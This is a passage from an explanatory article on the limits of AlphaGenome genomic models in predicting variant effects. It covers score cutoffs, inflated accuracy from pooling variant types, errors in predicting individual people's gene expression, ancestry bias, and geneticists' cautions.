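AlphaGenome 1's quantile scores don't solve this problem, because even a tiny effect can get a high score. *Identifying severe COVID-19 risk variants modulating enhancer reporter activity in lung cells* kept only predictions with quantile scores above 0.99 or below −0.99. With this cutoff, AlphaGenome 1 flagged 62% of the variants that changed activity in the laboratory, but also 47% of those that did not. Most of the flagged changes were in RNA, and their median raw score was −0.0069, a fall of less than 1%.

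AlphaGenome 2 gives raw scores without quantiles, so users can tell when an effect is tiny but not whether a moderate score is unusual. When a user asked on Google DeepMind's forum for a cutoff to classify variants as harmful, a team member replied, "We do not have a recommended cutoff", and added that the right calibration might differ between types of variant and measurement.

A researcher's own control variants should therefore be about as far from the gene as the variant being tested. The July preprint used 50 controls for each combination of gene and distance range. Scoring 50 controls for V2 and gene A in T cells would take around 100 runs of AlphaGenome 2. The controls should also lie on the same side of the gene as V2, because AlphaGenome 1 tends to predict larger RNA effects for variants to the left of a gene, according to a thread on Google DeepMind's forum.

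Pooling variants from different kinds of genomic region can also make a model look more accurate than it is, as Lu, Lin and Brandes (2026) found for large genomic models in general in *Genomic heterogeneity inflates the performance of variant pathogenicity predictions*. Suppose 30 of 100 variants near promoters are harmful, compared with 2 of 100 variants far from promoters. A score that recorded only whether a variant was near a promoter would have an AUC of 0.76, although it could not rank the variants within either group. Geneticists choosing between variants at one locus need results from tests that compare variants in the same kind of region.

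### Predicting differences between people

AlphaGenome 1 accepts any DNA sequence, so researchers can use it to predict how active each gene will be from a person's own genome. Shen (2025), in *AlphaGenome Enhances Personal Gene Expression Prediction but Retains Key Limitations*, did this for 300 genes in 953 GTEx donors. For each gene and tissue, Shen correlated predicted with measured expression across donors. A negative correlation means the model tends to predict higher expression for people whose measured expression is lower.

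AlphaGenome 1 had 2,459 positive correlations and 971 negative ones, so 28% had the wrong sign, compared with 55% for Enformer. At the gene *CUTALP*, the correlation in lung tissue went from −0.81 with Enformer to +0.82 with AlphaGenome 1. Shen deliberately included genes whose expression depends little on nearby DNA. For those genes the sign is mostly chance, so not all of the 28% are errors about real genetic effects. Even so, simple statistical models trained on the donors' own data generally did better.

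A model can rank variants well and still get the direction of differences between people wrong, because each person inherits many variants together and small errors for single variants can add up. Suppose a causal variant raises a gene's log expression by 0.20 and the model correctly predicts this. People who carry it also carry 100 linked variants that have no effect, but the model predicts a change for each, typically 0.03 in either direction. The causal variant would still rank far above the rest.

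But a prediction for a whole genome adds up the predicted effects of all the variants, including their errors. If the 100 errors are independent, their sum has a standard deviation of 0.03 × √100 = 0.30, which is larger than the true effect. In about a quarter of such cases the total is negative, so the model predicts lower expression for carriers who actually have higher expression. More simply, the same thing can happen when the model gives a causal variant a large score with the wrong sign. A test that ignores the sign would still count the variant as correctly identified, even though the model would get every comparison between people backwards.

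Variants can also change each other's effects. Bjerregaard and colleagues compared each mutation's effect in two versions of a regulatory element that differed by one other letter. AlphaGenome 1's predictions of how much the effect changed between versions had a correlation of 0.26 with the measured changes. Ignoring these interactions lowered the correlation for the mutations' effects only from 0.528 to 0.521, so they matter little to a researcher scoring one variant at a time.

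*Assessing large-scale genomic language models in predicting personal gene expression* reports that training on people's own genomes improved predictions for new people at genes the models had already seen. At genes left out of the training, the models still could not predict differences between people. The improvement did not carry over because, according to *A scalable approach to investigating sequence-to-function predictions from personal genomes*, it came mainly from learning which variants predict expression at a given gene, and only slightly from learning general rules of regulation. Biohub, a research organisation, has a separate model called VariantFormer, which its *Genomics research for all* describes as using an individual's genome to predict expression in different tissues.

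AlphaGenome 2 was not trained on individuals either, and Gayoso and colleagues' main tests concern single variants. Better scores for each variant should reduce the total error, but 100 small errors can still add up. Researchers can still use the model to study whether V2 alters gene A, but these limits are a good reason not to feed a patient's genome into it and treat the output as that patient's gene activity.

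### Ancestry

In *Evaluating sequence-to-function deep learning models for ancestry-stratified regulatory variant effect prediction*, Sun, Mews and colleagues (2026) tested AlphaGenome 1 and another model, Borzoi, on blood eQTLs from 224 African American, 209 Caribbean Hispanic and 235 non-Hispanic white participants in an Alzheimer's study.

For ordinary eQTLs within 3,000 letters of a gene's start, the models predicted the direction of the effect correctly only 50% to 55% of the time. Many of these variants are associated with expression only because people inherit them together with a causal variant, so a model that reads DNA can't be expected to predict their apparent effect. Among variants within the same distance that had a fine-mapping probability of at least 90%, the correlation between AlphaGenome 1's predictions and the measured effects was 0.75 in African Americans and 0.80 in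 non-Hispanic white participants. The Caribbean Hispanic group had too few such variants for an estimate.

AlphaGenome 1 separated probable causal variants from unlikely ones best in the African American group, with an AUC of 0.82 compared with 0.76 in each of the other two groups. African-ancestry populations tend to have shorter runs of linked variants, and the average credible set contained 22 variants in that group, 44 in the non-Hispanic white group and 53 in the Caribbean Hispanic group. Smaller credible sets identify the causal variants more precisely, which raises the score of any good model, so the higher AUC does not mean that AlphaGenome 1 models African American biology better. With comparison variants of intermediate probability, all three AUCs were lower, at 0.78 in the African American group and 0.72 and 0.71 in the others, but the gap was about the same.

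Ancestry can bias the results at two separate points. One is the reference genome, which Sun and colleagues describe as a mosaic drawn mainly from a single individual. The other is the choice of people in GWAS. Newzroom dot Africa gives the example of a 2022 blood-pressure analysis that drew on about 1,029,000 Europeans. The consequences depend on the use:

| Use | Effect of training on the reference genome | Effect of European bias in GWAS |
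|---|---|---|
| Scoring one known variant | Usually small, unless nearby variants change its effect | None |
| Explaining a GWAS locus | Usually small | Large: loci go undiscovered, and longer runs of linked variants leave more candidates |
| Looking up AlphaGenome 2's precomputed scores | Usually small | Variants found mainly in other populations may be missing |
| Predicting a person's gene activity | Potentially large, since people differ from the reference at many places | None directly |

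Predictions are also harder to check for some populations. Among the most probable causal variants scored with AlphaGenome 1, 94% of those from the non-Hispanic white group overlapped an eQTL in existing catalogues, compared with 82% from the African American group. A missing eQTL is therefore weaker evidence against a prediction about an African American patient's variant.

Nobody has repeated the comparison with AlphaGenome 2, and the ancestry of the donors who provided its single-cell data has not been published. Sun and colleagues used only whole blood, from fewer than 250 people per group, so even for AlphaGenome 1 their study could not rule out differences in particular cell types.

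### Geneticists' cautions

Outside geneticists have mostly welcomed AlphaGenome Atlas, the collection of precomputed AlphaGenome 1 predictions, but advise care. Greg Findlay of the Francis Crick Institute called it "a great resource" in Live Science's *Google DeepMind's latest AI tool promises a new era for genetics research*, which also warns that the predictions aren't always accurate.

*Unlocking the Regulatory Genome by ARGUS* (2026) describes an AI system that interprets single-letter variants by weighing evidence about particular transcription factors. Its developers looked up rs6983267, a variant near the cancer gene *MYC*, in the Atlas and found an impact score of 0.570, which they considered high. They still kept the Atlas out of their system's decisions, because a variant has the same impact score for every transcription factor, so the score could not help to choose between them,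 and because the more detailed predictions depended heavily on the type of sample.

Earlier comments on AlphaGenome 1 also apply to the Atlas. In Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations* (2026), Ben Lehner of the Wellcome Sanger Institute said that his institute had tested the model on more than half a million new experiments and that it performed very well but was "far from perfect". He attributed much of this to biological datasets that are too small and poorly standardised. Lehner receives some research funding from Google DeepMind. Robert Goldstone of the Crick said that gene expression also depends on environmental factors that the model cannot account for. AlphaGenome 2 partly addresses both problems by adding many more single-cell measurements and a condition that can reflect a cell's response to its surroundings.

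Google DeepMind's documentation lists several limits, including that performance on large structural changes to DNA is untested. After releasing AlphaGenome 1, the developers recalibrated its quantile scores on 18 June 2026 and fixed an error affecting insertions and deletions on 14 July. Anyone reusing older AlphaGenome 1 results should check when the scores were generated and rerun those that the corrections affect.
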